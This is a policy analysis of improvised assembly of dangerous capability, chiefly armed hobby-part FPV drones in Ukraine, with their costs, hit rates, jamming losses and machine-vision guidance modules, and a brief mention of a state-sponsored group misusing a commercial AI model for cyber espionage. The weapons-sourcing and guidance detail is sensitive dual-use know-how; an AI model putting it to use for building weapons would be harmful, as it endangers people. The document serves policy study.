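# Dangerous capability assembled from commercial AI parts

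## The claim and the terms it needs

In AI safety and security policy, a threat model describes who might cause harm, with what means, by what steps and against what. In one such model, a person or group assembles a dangerous capability from commercial AI parts. They buy some parts, download others and join them into something that works, without running a weapons laboratory or training an AI system. Most of the attention goes to two cases, armed drones built from hobby parts in Ukraine and hacking agents made by wrapping an ordinary language model in open-source software. Both raise the question of whether dangerous capability comes more often from people joining available parts than from formal programs set up to produce it.

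The answer affects where governments and AI developers should look. An inspector can visit a laboratory, and a company can test a model before selling access to it. Neither check will necessarily catch a dangerous capability that someone else later assembles from parts that each looked harmless.

### The terms

A householder choosing a lock has a threat model, such as an opportunist on foot who tries the back door to steal a bicycle. AI researchers also use the phrase for the work of producing one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes threat modelling as finding weaknesses in an AI model or system and anticipating how someone could exploit or misuse it. Whoever writes a threat model also decides what to leave out. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, leaves out agents that work on their own over long stretches, which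 is a large omission if the concern is assembled systems.

*FUSE* gives a useful definition of dangerous capability in a model: the ability to move an adversary along a path towards misuse. Such a capability can exist without causing harm, because harm also depends on things such as where someone deploys the model, what the user intends and what filters are in place. Hardware can be a dangerous capability in the same sense, so a drone that can carry an explosive counts even if no one ever flies it.

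A *component* is a part that someone can obtain ready-made, such as a motor, a webcam, a software library, an AI model or paid access to one. *Improvised assembly* means joining components into a working system without a dedicated development program. For example, a parent might make a baby monitor out of an old phone and a free motion-detection app. A *formal program* is an organised, funded effort by a state, a military, a company or a laboratory to develop a capability, such as a carmaker's five-year project to design a new engine. The military can belong to a non-state group. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) describes dedicated drone units in the Chin National Army, an armed group in Myanmar, and in Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew Syria's Assad government in December 2024.

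An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs, and its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that hold what it learned. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Someone who copies one onto a laptop can use it offline. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, so it can monitor use and cut off customers.

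A *scaffold* is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, a plan and repeated attempts, so that it can act. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a calculator app that a model can use when it does mathematics. An *agent* is a model inside a scaffold, carrying out a task over many steps. An agent booking a holiday will search for flights, compare prices, fill in the form and try another site if the first one fails. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent, but people supervise their agents to very different degrees.

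Joining a model to other software is ordinary work. Bengio and colleagues call it system integration, and their example is a company that combines a general-purpose model with content filters and a user interface to make a chatbot. An improviser does the same kind of work with other parts, and can leave out the filters.

### Who builds, and from what

Arguments about this threat model tend to conflate who the builder is (a state, a company, a gang or a volunteer) with whether the parts are purpose-made or available to anyone. Neither implies the other, though people pair "amateur" with "commercial" and "state" with "purpose-made" as if it did.

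In this report, a part is "commercial" if the public can get it, including as a free download, whatever its maker intended. Software for authorised security testing is made to break into computers, but it counts as commercial if anyone can download it. A purpose-made part is one that the builder had to develop, or that nobody offers on the open market.

| Builder | Purpose-made parts | Commercial parts |
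| --- | --- | --- |
| State, military or large company | A cruise missile; Stuxnet, the software that disrupted Iran's nuclear program | Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb; state-sponsored hackers using a rented AI model |
| Armed group, gang, volunteer or individual | Drone parts that Hayat Tahrir al-Sham made on 3D printers; a gang's own malware | A lone attacker with a shop-bought drone; an amateur with a rented AI model |

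The top right cell causes the most trouble. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine released dozens of small drones from a truck trailer near a Russian airbase and damaged or destroyed aircraft worth billions of dollars. The underlying hardware and software were commodity products available to everyone, according to *Moving Targets*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a similar case from the same year, a hacking operation that misused the company's own commercial model and that the company attributed to a state-sponsored group. For their other tools, the attackers relied "overwhelmingly on open source penetration testing tools" and developed little malware of their own, according to a passage from Anthropic's report quoted in a reader comment on *AI as Cyberattacker*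 (2025), a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier.

These two cases could count as successes for either assembly or formal programs. Anyone could have obtained the parts, but a state provided the planning, the intelligence about the target and the money. Whether the cases support the threat model therefore depends on how they are classified, so a fair tally has to record the builder and the parts separately.

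The bottom right cell raises a different problem. An amateur may spend only a weekend building a hacking agent, but the model inside it can come from a laboratory that spent billions of dollars. Nearly every assembly, even the most amateurish, therefore depends on a formal program at some earlier stage. The contrast between parts and programs can rest on whether any such program was meant to produce the dangerous capability, but not on whether a program was involved at all. A company that makes camera drones for wedding photographers has no such aim. A laboratory that trains a model to write and repair software is harder to classify, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

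Some systems also don't fit neatly into one column. Paterson and Khalil report that the Chin National Army's unit buys ordinary drones and adds anti-jamming technology to them. These drones are mostly commercial, but they may need the added technology to stay in the air.

### Three versions of the claim

"Dangerous capability mostly comes from assembly" can mean at least three things: that most harmful incidents involve assembled systems (frequency), that the worst harms involve them (severity), or that new dangerous capabilities appear in them first (origin). Someone can consistently believe any one of these and reject the other two.

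Frequency and severity describe actual or possible harm, while origin concerns capability, which can exist for years without hurting anyone. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) makes a related distinction between evidence of potentially dangerous capabilities, actual harms and long-term, high-impact risks. People often use evidence of one kind to argue for a claim about another. But the number of incidents can rise alarmingly without any of them being severe, and a startling laboratory demonstration may have harmed no one.

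*Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026) reports that lone attackers and small cells are increasingly trying to use commercial drones, helped by easy purchase, 3D printers and manuals that terrorist groups put online. The drones they can buy carry limited payloads, so more attempts of this kind would support the frequency version of the claim but barely affect the case for the severity version.

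### What people expected in 2018

The threat model is older than today's language models. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) surveyed how attackers might use AI. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before and covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. The University of Cambridge's accompanying announcement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, extended the forecast of growing cybercrime and drone misuse to a decade.

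Brundage and colleagues noted that attackers may struggle to get powerful computers or drones but can copy programs, and that researchers were reproducing many new algorithms within days or weeks of publication. They also argued that once someone has trained a system for a task, running more copies costs far less than hiring more people. They concluded that more actors would be able to carry out familiar attacks, would attack more often, and would go after targets that had not been worth the effort before.

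*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described something very close to assembly for physical attacks. Only countries that could afford weapons such as cruise missiles had been able to strike precisely from a long distance, and customisable robots were ending that. Islamic State and Hamas had already attacked with drones under human control. Open-source programs that could add autonomy, such as those for face detection, navigation and swarm coordination, were easy to find. In one of the report's fictional scenarios, an assassin kills a finance minister with a bomb inside an office cleaning robot. Hundreds of robots of the same make are sold in Berlin every week, and the buyer paid cash at an office supply store.

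They leaned the other way on severity. They expected militaries and police forces to keep their advantage in resources and technology after AI arrived. They also judged the largest-scale harms, such as an attack on a facility holding weapons of mass destruction, to be the least likely, because the organisations with most to lose would adopt defences. But they added that some of the most worrying attacks might come from small groups or individuals with very unusual aims. They said little directly about origin. In their ransomware scenario, though, a new way of finding software flaws first helps large companies and Western governments protect themselves, and criminals start using it a year or two later.

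At the time of their forecast, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, and warned that outsiders might not be able to tell one from human labour or simple automation. They cited a survey in which 62% of attendees at Black Hat, a hacking conference, expected AI attacks within a year. Their forecast covered the five years to 2023. In July 2026 Casper and colleagues wrote that misuse incidents had "grown precipitously", with cyberattacks among the main examples. The general direction of the forecast was therefore right, but this doesn't show that improvisers account for the growth, because the total includes incidents caused by states, gangs and teenagers.

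### What would count for and against each version

The best evidence on frequency would be a set of incidents collected without regard to the parts involved, then sorted by builder and by parts. A clear majority built from commercial parts would support the claim, and a majority built from purpose-made parts would count against it. However, the claim could be true but uninteresting. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that criminals use electricity, software and computer networks like everyone else, since at some point using a general-purpose technology is easier than avoiding it. For the finding to mean much, the parts must have done something for the attacker that older means would not have done. Bengio and colleagues call this comparison marginal risk, meaning how far the release of a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A gang that wrote its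 scam emails by hand last year and uses a chatbot this year may have gained volume, but it has gained no new ability. Public records will probably also overrepresent amateurs, because states are better at hiding their operations.

The severity version depends on a handful of events. It would be supported if assembled systems ranked near the top of a list of the worst attacks and did damage that their builders could not have done otherwise. It would be weakened if purpose-made weapons and custom malware topped the list, or if assembled attacks kept running into a physical limit such as payload. That evidence would count less against severity than against frequency, since a single extreme event could overturn it. The measure of severity also needs to be chosen in advance. Dass notes that attacks with small payloads can still have a large psychological effect, so a ranking by deaths may differ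 from a ranking by fear. The ranking also depends on whether the unit is a single strike or a whole war, since a war can kill many people through thousands of small drone strikes.

The origin version of the claim can be tested by comparing dates. A capability that improvisers demonstrated before any military, company or laboratory had it would support the claim, and an earlier record from a formal program would refute that instance. Such records are hard to find because a military that got there first has little reason to disclose it. The capability must also be new. A hobby drone that hits a vehicle several kilometres away does not qualify, because guided missiles did the same thing decades ago. The drone costs a tiny fraction as much, which greatly affects how often such attacks happen but not where the ability originated. An ability that appeared when outsiders put a released model into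 a scaffold would be stronger evidence if the model's developer had looked for it before release and failed to find it.

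## Armed drones built from hobby parts in Ukraine

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, people bought small quadcopters (drones with four propellers) mostly for filming and racing. Ukrainian soldiers turned both kinds into weapons. Camera drones, especially the folding Mavic from the Chinese company DJI, hover steadily and send back clear video. Soldiers used them to find the enemy, correct artillery fire and drop small munitions. Racing drones are fast and agile but hard to fly. They are called first-person-view (FPV) drones because the pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Soldiers who had raced them as a hobby added warheads and flew them into targets, using each drone once as a small guided missile.

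Islamic State had armed consumer drones in Iraq several years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Ukrainians had worked on reusable bomber drones since 2014 or 2015, according to a 2025 Kyiv School of Economics study of Ukraine's drone industry. The invasion left Ukraine desperately short of firepower. The study puts Russian artillery fire in 2022 at 40,000–60,000 rounds a day and Ukrainian fire at 5,000–7,000. Guided weapons from Ukraine's partners arrived too slowly to close the gap, and Russian countermeasures were effective against them.

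### Why hobby parts were good enough

Consumers had already paid for most of the engineering. DJI put the profits from its first camera drones into research and released better models every year, and by 2025 a Mavic cost about a tenth as much as a comparable military drone. Factories were also mass-producing motors, cameras and control electronics for hobbyists. In 2025 a basic FPV drone cost less than $500 to build.

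The parts were also compatible with one another. Because racing pilots crash often, the hobby market sells them separate modules from many makers, so a military unit could change one part without redesigning the drone. When Russian jammers blocked particular radio frequencies, engineers and volunteers were able to adapt the control radio quickly because its design was open. When a drone failed before launch, the crew often stripped it for spares.

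Soldiers modified drones themselves and told manufacturers what had gone wrong in combat. A volunteer project called Victory Drones taught civilians to assemble simple drones at home, and one person might make ten a month. Charitable foundations such as Come Back Alive bought drones for units, often sooner than the government could, and passed pilots' complaints on to manufacturers. The Kyiv School of Economics researchers describe innovation cycles of weeks rather than years. Someone elsewhere with the same parts couldn't match that pace without large numbers of pilots flying in combat every day.

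Money alone didn't produce the same result for the Pentagon. Its Replicator program had around half a billion dollars for low-cost drones but, according to the same study, yielded a few thousand before the government dropped it.

### Output, and what the drones hit

Ukraine made about 800,000 military drones of all kinds in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. The government had aimed to buy 4.5 million FPV drones alone in 2025. The armed forces received 3 million, according to the defence minister's figure in Hubina (2025), *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*. That was a third below the target but almost two and a half times as many as the year before. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, estimates that Russia made around 2 million FPV drones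 in 2025.

Estimates for 2026 are higher but vary. *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported in July that observers expected 6–7 million FPV drones. That month President Volodymyr Zelensky put output of all types at 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In November Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated 8–9 million FPV drones in an interview summarised in РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. Procurement figures make the high estimate plausible. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reported that deliveries to the defence ministry's procurement agency had risen almost 3.7-fold from the same period of 2025. The agency supplied 2.4 million FPV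 drones in 2025, so if FPV deliveries grew at that rate all year, it would supply nearly 9 million in 2026.

Small drones accounted for 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian systems, according to the most widely quoted estimate. It comes from Watling and Reynolds's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, published in February 2025 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They had visited several brigades at the front in November 2024 and January 2025, and described their report as field notes, not an academic study.

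Ukrainian figures are higher. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* reports that the defence ministry counted 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025, all confirmed on video, and credited drones with four out of five of the targets Ukraine hit. By September 2026, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov was putting drones' share of strikes above 95%, according to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026).

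These percentages aren't directly comparable, because some count wrecked equipment and others count strikes. They probably also overstate the role of drones. Ukrainian units earn points for confirmed kills, which they can exchange for more equipment, so drone pilots have a strong incentive to submit the footage their drones record, while mortar crews usually have no footage to submit.

FPV drones are accurate, and their pilots can see who is in front of the camera, yet Russian pilots in southern Ukraine have hit civilians so often that people call the attacks a "human safari". The Institute for the Study of War notes that a United Nations inquiry found these attacks to be war crimes and crimes against humanity.

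### How often they fail

The best-known criticism of FPV drones, *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), draws on the six months that Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent flying them with a Ukrainian team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. By his count, the drone hit its target and exploded in 43% of sorties. Success fell to between 20 and 30% when he included missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference.

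Enemy jamming brought down 31% of sorties, Ukrainian jamming about 3%, and interference from other drones at least 3%. In about 10%, the drone reached the target but the warhead didn't go off. If these categories don't overlap, crashes, dead batteries and misses account for only about a tenth of sorties. A better radio link would therefore probably have helped his team far more than better flying. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that stopped them taking off, though crews could sometimes fix it.

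Watling and Reynolds similarly found that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones didn't reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill.

Jajcay's more damaging complaint is that most of his team's sorties were sent to finish off targets that a mortar or a reusable drone had already hit. Fewer than 10% were missions that only an FPV drone could have done, and he couldn't remember a single strike beyond mortar range. A sortie took 15 minutes and used about $500 of materiel, while a good mortar crew could land a shell in five minutes for under $100. He would advise NATO armies to skip FPV drones and buy a purpose-built weapon such as the American Switchblade for the rare precision strike. If his team was typical, the 60–70% figure overstates what drones added, because a vehicle that a mortar had already disabled could still be credited to drones.

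The price comparison is weaker than it looks because it compares the cost of one sortie with that of one shell, rather than the cost per hit. At $500 a sortie and a 43% success rate, each hit cost his team about $1,160. The mortar is therefore cheaper only if it needs fewer than 12 shells per hit, and he doesn't report how many it needed. Ukraine was also short of shells. According to the Kyiv School of Economics, the army's drone branch estimates an average cost of $850 per target damaged, though that average covers more than FPV drones.

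European Security & Defence's *Beyond the drone line* (2025) acknowledged that FPV drones had received outsized attention because their videos make good propaganda, but argued that the drones had increasingly earned their reputation. Jajcay expected better manufacturing and radios to fix some of the faults. He had no experience with the newer drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. These drones cost about twice as much and snag on obstacles.

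Doubts about drones have persisted as their numbers have grown. Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles* reported that Justin Bronk of RUSI has warned Western armed forces against relying on drones as heavily as Ukraine does, given the problems Ukrainian forces are having with them. His advice is for countries that can afford aircraft and artillery, and someone with neither doesn't have those alternatives to drones.

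### How a weapon that usually misses can dominate

If each drone costs *c* and has a probability *p* of hitting, the average cost of a hit is *c*/*p*. At $500 per drone and a 20% chance of hitting, which is at the pessimistic end of the estimates, a hit costs $2,500 on average, still very little to spend on hitting a gun or an armoured vehicle.

Sending more drones at a target also makes a hit more likely. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* drones hits is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ten drones with a 20% chance each have an 89% chance of at least one hit, and together they cost $5,000. A good missile might have the same chance with one shot, but an army that owns a few hundred missiles has to save them for important targets, while Ukrainian pilots use FPV drones on individual soldiers.

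This arithmetic assumes that the drones fail independently, which isn't true under jamming. An active jammer stops every radio-controlled drone in the area, so ten drones do no better than one. Jajcay found that operations became practically impossible whenever the Russians had jammers running. Buying more of the same drone doesn't solve that, so makers turned to fibre-optic cable and to software that steers the last stretch without a pilot. The arithmetic also leaves out the crew. Basic training takes about five weeks, and a really good pilot needs months.

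Ukraine's drones made 819,737 confirmed strikes in 2025, or about 27 for every 100 FPV drones the armed forces received that year. The true hit rate could be lower, because the total includes strikes by reusable bombers, or higher, because some drones were still in storage and some hits went unconfirmed. Most of the drones probably hit nothing, but drones still did most of the recorded damage.

Drones in these numbers change how soldiers behave even where none strikes. Early in the war, Russian infantry attacked in groups of 30 to 50. In the РБК-Україна interview, Firsov says they now attack in groups of two to four because there are so many drones.

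### From workshops to a state industry

The state soon became the main customer. Volunteers had provided drones while the defence ministry's contracts were getting started, according to the Kyiv School of Economics, but by 2025 the ministry's procurement agency was supplying 2.4 million of the 3 million FPV drones, mostly under direct contracts with manufacturers. OSW (2025), a Warsaw research centre, put that year's state budget for Ukrainian-made drones at 775 billion hryvnias, about $18.5 billion, with another $5 billion added in July.

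The ministry kept some of the old flexibility by letting brigades buy from suppliers they trust and letting units choose equipment from a state-backed online store with 1,800 items. *What do front-line units pick most...* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that units had ordered more than $2 billion of equipment from the store by November 2026, and that goods in stock arrived in about eight days.

In 2022 and 2023 most drone makers used radios, cameras and navigation modules from the hobby market, which they could order online. Jamming then created a need for technology that the mass market didn't sell, according to Kyiv School of Economics researchers. Specialised military equipment often cost too much or stopped working just as quickly. So in 2024 and 2025 Ukrainian firms developed their own radios that hop between frequencies, navigation systems that work without satellites, and software that can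 follow a target or coordinate several drones. But only 38% of manufacturers of drones, jammers and similar systems got more than half their components from Ukraine or the West.

Ukraine's drone effort began as improvisation, but with $18.5 billion in state funding it is now a formal program. This distinction matters for the three versions of the claim because most of the damage came late. FPV strikes were few in 2022, but by 2025 Ukrainian forces were using the drones against 30,000–45,000 targets a month, and it would be wrong to attribute all of those strikes to improvisers.

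The drones are a better example in terms of who developed them. Soldiers and volunteers worked out how to give a small unit a precision weapon for a few hundred dollars. Ministries followed, and the Pentagon came later still. Precision strike was not new, but the low price and the range of people who could use it were. However, these improvisers belonged to an army at war, which supplied the munitions, reconnaissance and steady stream of targets that hobby suppliers did not provide.

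### State operations with commercial parts

In Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine used 117 quadcopters to hit 41 aircraft at four Russian airfields, causing more than $7 billion in damage, according to Science at Risk's *The FPV war* (2026). The aircraft included 34% of Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers. These totals come from Ukraine, which carried out the attack. Even at $5,000 each, ten times the price of a basic model, the drones would have cost less than $600,000 in total. The pilots controlled them over the Russian mobile phone network, so the communications link was also a commercial service.

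Building the drones for Spiderweb was easier than smuggling them across a hostile country to four military sites, which took an intelligence service. The operation is therefore evidence that weapons made from commercial parts can do severe harm, but weak evidence that amateurs could do the same.

Russia's state drone program builds the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone, under the name Geran-2, and Russia launches thousands of them each month. The airframe is purpose-made, but Russia fills it with commercial electronics, many of them smuggled from the West. One estimate puts the price of a Shahed at $35,000, while the Kyiv School of Economics study gives a figure of up to $200,000. A surface-to-air missile to stop one costs between $400,000 and $1 million, so each Shahed shot down this way costs Ukraine more than it cost Russia. Ukraine at one point shot down over 90% of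 Shaheds, but the share fell as the barrages grew. Ukrainian firms have since built inexpensive drones that ram or shoot down Shaheds, and recorded the first confirmed interceptions in early 2025.

RUSI researchers found that only about 10% of Ukraine's long-range drones reach their targets when Russia defends a site well, as Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reported. But Russia has too many sites to defend them all.

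### Groups without a state behind them

Islamic State began arming consumer drones in the mid-2010s and was the first group to do so on a large scale. It was more organised than most such groups. A central committee for military manufacturing ran the drone effort, standardised munitions and bought parts through front companies, and the group could experiment in territory it controlled. The drone effort was therefore also a formal program, though no state ran it. The drones frightened soldiers and delayed operations but did little serious damage, and American jamming stopped most of them.

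Far more groups have armed drones now. In *What's driving conflict today*, ACLED, an organisation that records political violence around the world, counts 469 non-state armed groups that used drones in an attack at least once in five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. A group that did so once counts the same as one that does so weekly, so the figure measures spread more than capability. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) placed more than 90% of such attacks in the Middle East and North Africa, home to Hamas and the Houthis, both of which have had Iranian help.

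Drone attacks are also increasing quickly outside Ukraine, though from a low base. In Colombia, they rose from 38 in 2024 to 149 in 2025 by one count, and from 61 to 333 by the defence ministry's, The Guardian reported. Analysts recorded nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents across Africa in 2025, almost three times the previous year's number, according to ADF Magazine. By comparison, Ukrainian drone units reported nearly 60 confirmed strikes about every 40 minutes.

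The technique has spread beyond Ukraine. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis et al., 2026) describes videos from Mali, 5,000 km from Ukraine, in which FPV drones dive at Russian military vehicles. Separatists and an al-Qaeda affiliate filmed the videos during a joint offensive against Mali's army and its Russian paramilitary allies. These two groups carried out more than half of Africa's insurgent drone attacks in 2025.

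Armed groups elsewhere don't have the large numbers of drones that make up for a poor hit rate in Ukraine. A group with 20 drones can't absorb the loss of 15. But it may lose fewer if its targets don't have jammers, and a rural police station is unlikely to have one. Enemy jamming was the largest single cause of failure for Jajcay's team, and 62% of the sorties that jamming didn't bring down succeeded. Allen (2026), in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, concludes that easier access to drones has given non-state groups an advantage, and that African governments will need several layers of defence.

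In Sudan, the deadliest recent case outside Ukraine, both sides get drones with outside help. Drones killed at least 2,670 people there in 2025, by ACLED's count. Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt supply the army's drones, and networks linked to the United Arab Emirates supply its opponents, the Rapid Support Forces, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). Other groups are looking for similar help. In Somalia, al-Shabaab and the local branch of Islamic State are both working with the Houthis to develop their own drones, although ADF Magazine notes that the two groups still have little capacity for attacks.

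## Adding machine vision to a cheap drone

Enemy jamming was the most common cause of failure in Jajcay's team. Russian units often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach only 200–300 metres, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A drone can therefore lose its radio link with only seconds left to fly, and a terminal guidance module steers it for those seconds without the pilot.

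The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a machine-vision add-on called TFL-1, which consists of a camera and a small computer board and costs $50–100. The pilot flies to the area by radio, finds a target in the video and flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the target from frame to frame and another flies the drone, while a small neural network keeps updating the target's outline. If jamming then cuts the radio link, the drone keeps following the target.

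NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash showed that the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick. The drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car.

Guidance also helps where nobody is jamming. Hills and buildings can block the radio signal, and video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a moving vehicle hard to hit. But TFL-1 takes over only for about the last 500 metres, so the pilot still has to get the drone that close, and some Russian jammers cover much larger areas. A guided drone will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thinnest.

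### Tracking, recognising and selecting

People call a drone "AI-powered" for several different abilities. The simplest is tracking, which means following an object that a person has pointed out. Tracking software can follow a truck without identifying it as one, because it only has to match each frame of video with the last. The American company Skydio put object tracking into consumer drones in 2014, and people used it to film athletes.

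Recognition means assigning an object to a category, such as tank, van or soldier. A developer has to train a model to do this on labelled pictures. CSIS reports that recognition on Ukrainian drones used to work at 300 metres and now works at about 1 km in combat, or 2 km in ideal conditions. The software may only draw boxes around possible targets and leave the choice to the pilot.

Selection means that the software chooses which object to attack and no person confirms the choice. The US Defense Department calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone that can already recognise tanks and steer itself may become autonomous in this sense with little more than the removal of the step in which a pilot confirms the target. Two drones with identical hardware can therefore differ greatly in how much control a person has.

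### Which parts anyone can get

Most of a guidance module comes from civilian technology. According to CSIS, Ukrainian engineers start from open-source vision software and existing models, and train small models on small datasets so that they run on cheap processors. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, trained its recognition software on publicly available data and uses ArduPilot, a free autopilot program. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, previously ran a company that sold a million pet cameras that throw treats.

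Makers also sell the module separately from the drone, so one design can go into many airframes. TFL-1 was already flying on one company's drone when the Ukrainian military approved it on a second company's in July 2026, as 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026) reported. The Fourth Law has since merged with Odd Systems, which Azhnyuk also runs. More than 200 drone manufacturers use the two firms' technologies, including products such as thermal cameras, according to Tech.eu's *Fourth Law and Odd Systems merge as Ukraine's defencetech sector scales internationally* (2026). ZIR's module, however, took several weeks to a month to integrate with each new drone.

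Battlefield data is much harder to get. A team in Ukraine's defence ministry built a large collection of combat footage, which volunteers and companies labelled to a common standard. The team has a separate set for testing, which includes tanks painted in different colours, covered by nets or hidden in bushes. It lets approved developers train models on selected footage inside a protected system. Developers have to keep retraining their models because each side keeps changing its decoys and camouflage.

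They also encrypt the finished software. CSIS found that an opponent can copy drone hardware within weeks, but that encrypted software takes much longer to reproduce. Encryption protects a particular product but doesn't stop anyone from writing their own software from the same open-source starting point.

An improviser without battlefield footage would therefore find tracking easier to obtain than dependable recognition. Even developers with access to the front struggle. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which draws on reporting by Le Monde, says an engineer in a Ukrainian brigade called reliable performance "extremely difficult", especially recognising soldiers on foot without advanced optics.

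### How much guidance improves the odds

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Hitting a target then requires one or two drones instead of eight or nine, and training takes between 30 minutes and a day.

These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials, drone pilots and manufacturers. Interviewees from several organisations agreed on the success rates, which is stronger evidence than a single company's claim, but the rates are estimates and some of the interviewees sell modules.

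The report's summary of the gain doesn't match its own percentages. It describes strikes as "three to four times more likely to succeed", but the midpoints of the two ranges are 15% and 75%, a fivefold increase. The ranges allow an increase as small as three and a half times (from 20% to 70%) or as large as eight times (from 10% to 80%). The number of drones per target fits the percentages better. A hit takes about eight drones on average at a 12% success rate, and between one and two at 75%.

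The estimated gain depends even more on the baseline. CSIS puts the typical success rate at 10–15% for cheap FPV drones but 30–50% for highly skilled pilots, whose rate machine vision would roughly double. Watling and Reynolds's figures imply that 20–40% of FPV drones reached their targets, a rate that machine vision would multiply by about two and a half. The makers of TFL-1 claim two to four times as many hits. Defence Matters' *Ukraine's low-cost 'fire-and-forget' kit brings autonomy to the FPV battlefield* noted that nobody had published independent test data, or figures for how often the module locks on to the wrong object.

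Velhan reports that all of the first ten TFL-1 drones in one unit's trials hit their targets, but a pilot in another brigade said that only about half of the brigade's first 20 combat strikes succeeded. If the true success rate were 75%, the chance of ten or fewer hits in 20 strikes would be only about 1 in 70. The brigade was new to the system and may have improved, but its results suggest that a 70–80% success rate is more typical of good conditions than average ones.

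Jajcay's tally allows another rough check. About 68% of the sorties that his team didn't lose to any kind of interference succeeded, and half of the rest failed because the warhead didn't explode. If the drones lost to interference would otherwise have done as well as the others, protecting them completely would have raised the team's success rate from 43% to 68%. Better aim could have added a little more. So 70–80% is possible, but only if almost everything else goes well.

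A soldier can learn to use the automatic mode in less than a day, but still needs basic FPV training to fly the drone by hand until the target is in view. The module probably replaces mainly the months of practice a pilot would otherwise need to get good at the final dive.

### Cost per hit

A $500 drone that succeeds 15% of the time costs about $3,300 per hit ($500 divided by 0.15). If a $100 module raises the success rate to 75%, the cost per hit falls to $800.

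The table below varies both assumptions, starting from the same $500 drone.

| Price of module | Cost per hit at 30% success | At 50% | At 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | $1,830 | $1,100 | $730 |
| $100 | $2,000 | $1,200 | $800 |
| $200 | $2,330 | $1,400 | $930 |
| $500 | $3,330 | $2,000 | $1,330 |

The success rate affects the cost of a hit far more than the price of the module does. Raising the module's price from $100 to $200 increases the cost of a hit by a sixth, while a fall in success from 75% to 50% increases it by half. A $500 module doubles the price of the drone, but the cost of a hit stays the same if the module raises success from 15% to 30%.

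The module saves less money for teams that already hit more often. Jajcay's team, with a 43% success rate, was spending about $1,160 per hit. With a $100 module and the 50% success rate that the other brigade reported, it would have spent $1,200 per hit and saved nothing. At 75%, it would have saved about a third. The module is therefore worth most to inexperienced pilots and to units facing heavy jamming.

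Machine vision has a second benefit that averages don't show. Sending extra drones doesn't help against an active jammer unless each drone can lock on from outside the jammer's range. But drones with the same software share its weaknesses. A decoy that fools one will probably fool the others, and fog will hamper them all.

### How many drones have it

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. By late 2025 around 20 brigades were using TFL-1, and by October 2026 dozens of units were using The Fourth Law's autonomous drone, according to NPR. Germany is paying for 50,000 FPV drones with targeting software from the American company Auterion (Chiu, 2026, *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine*). That order is five times the 2024 purchase, but still less than 1% of the 6 million or more FPV drones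 that observers expected Ukraine to make in 2026. Other orders raise the total share of AI-enhanced drones by an uncertain amount.

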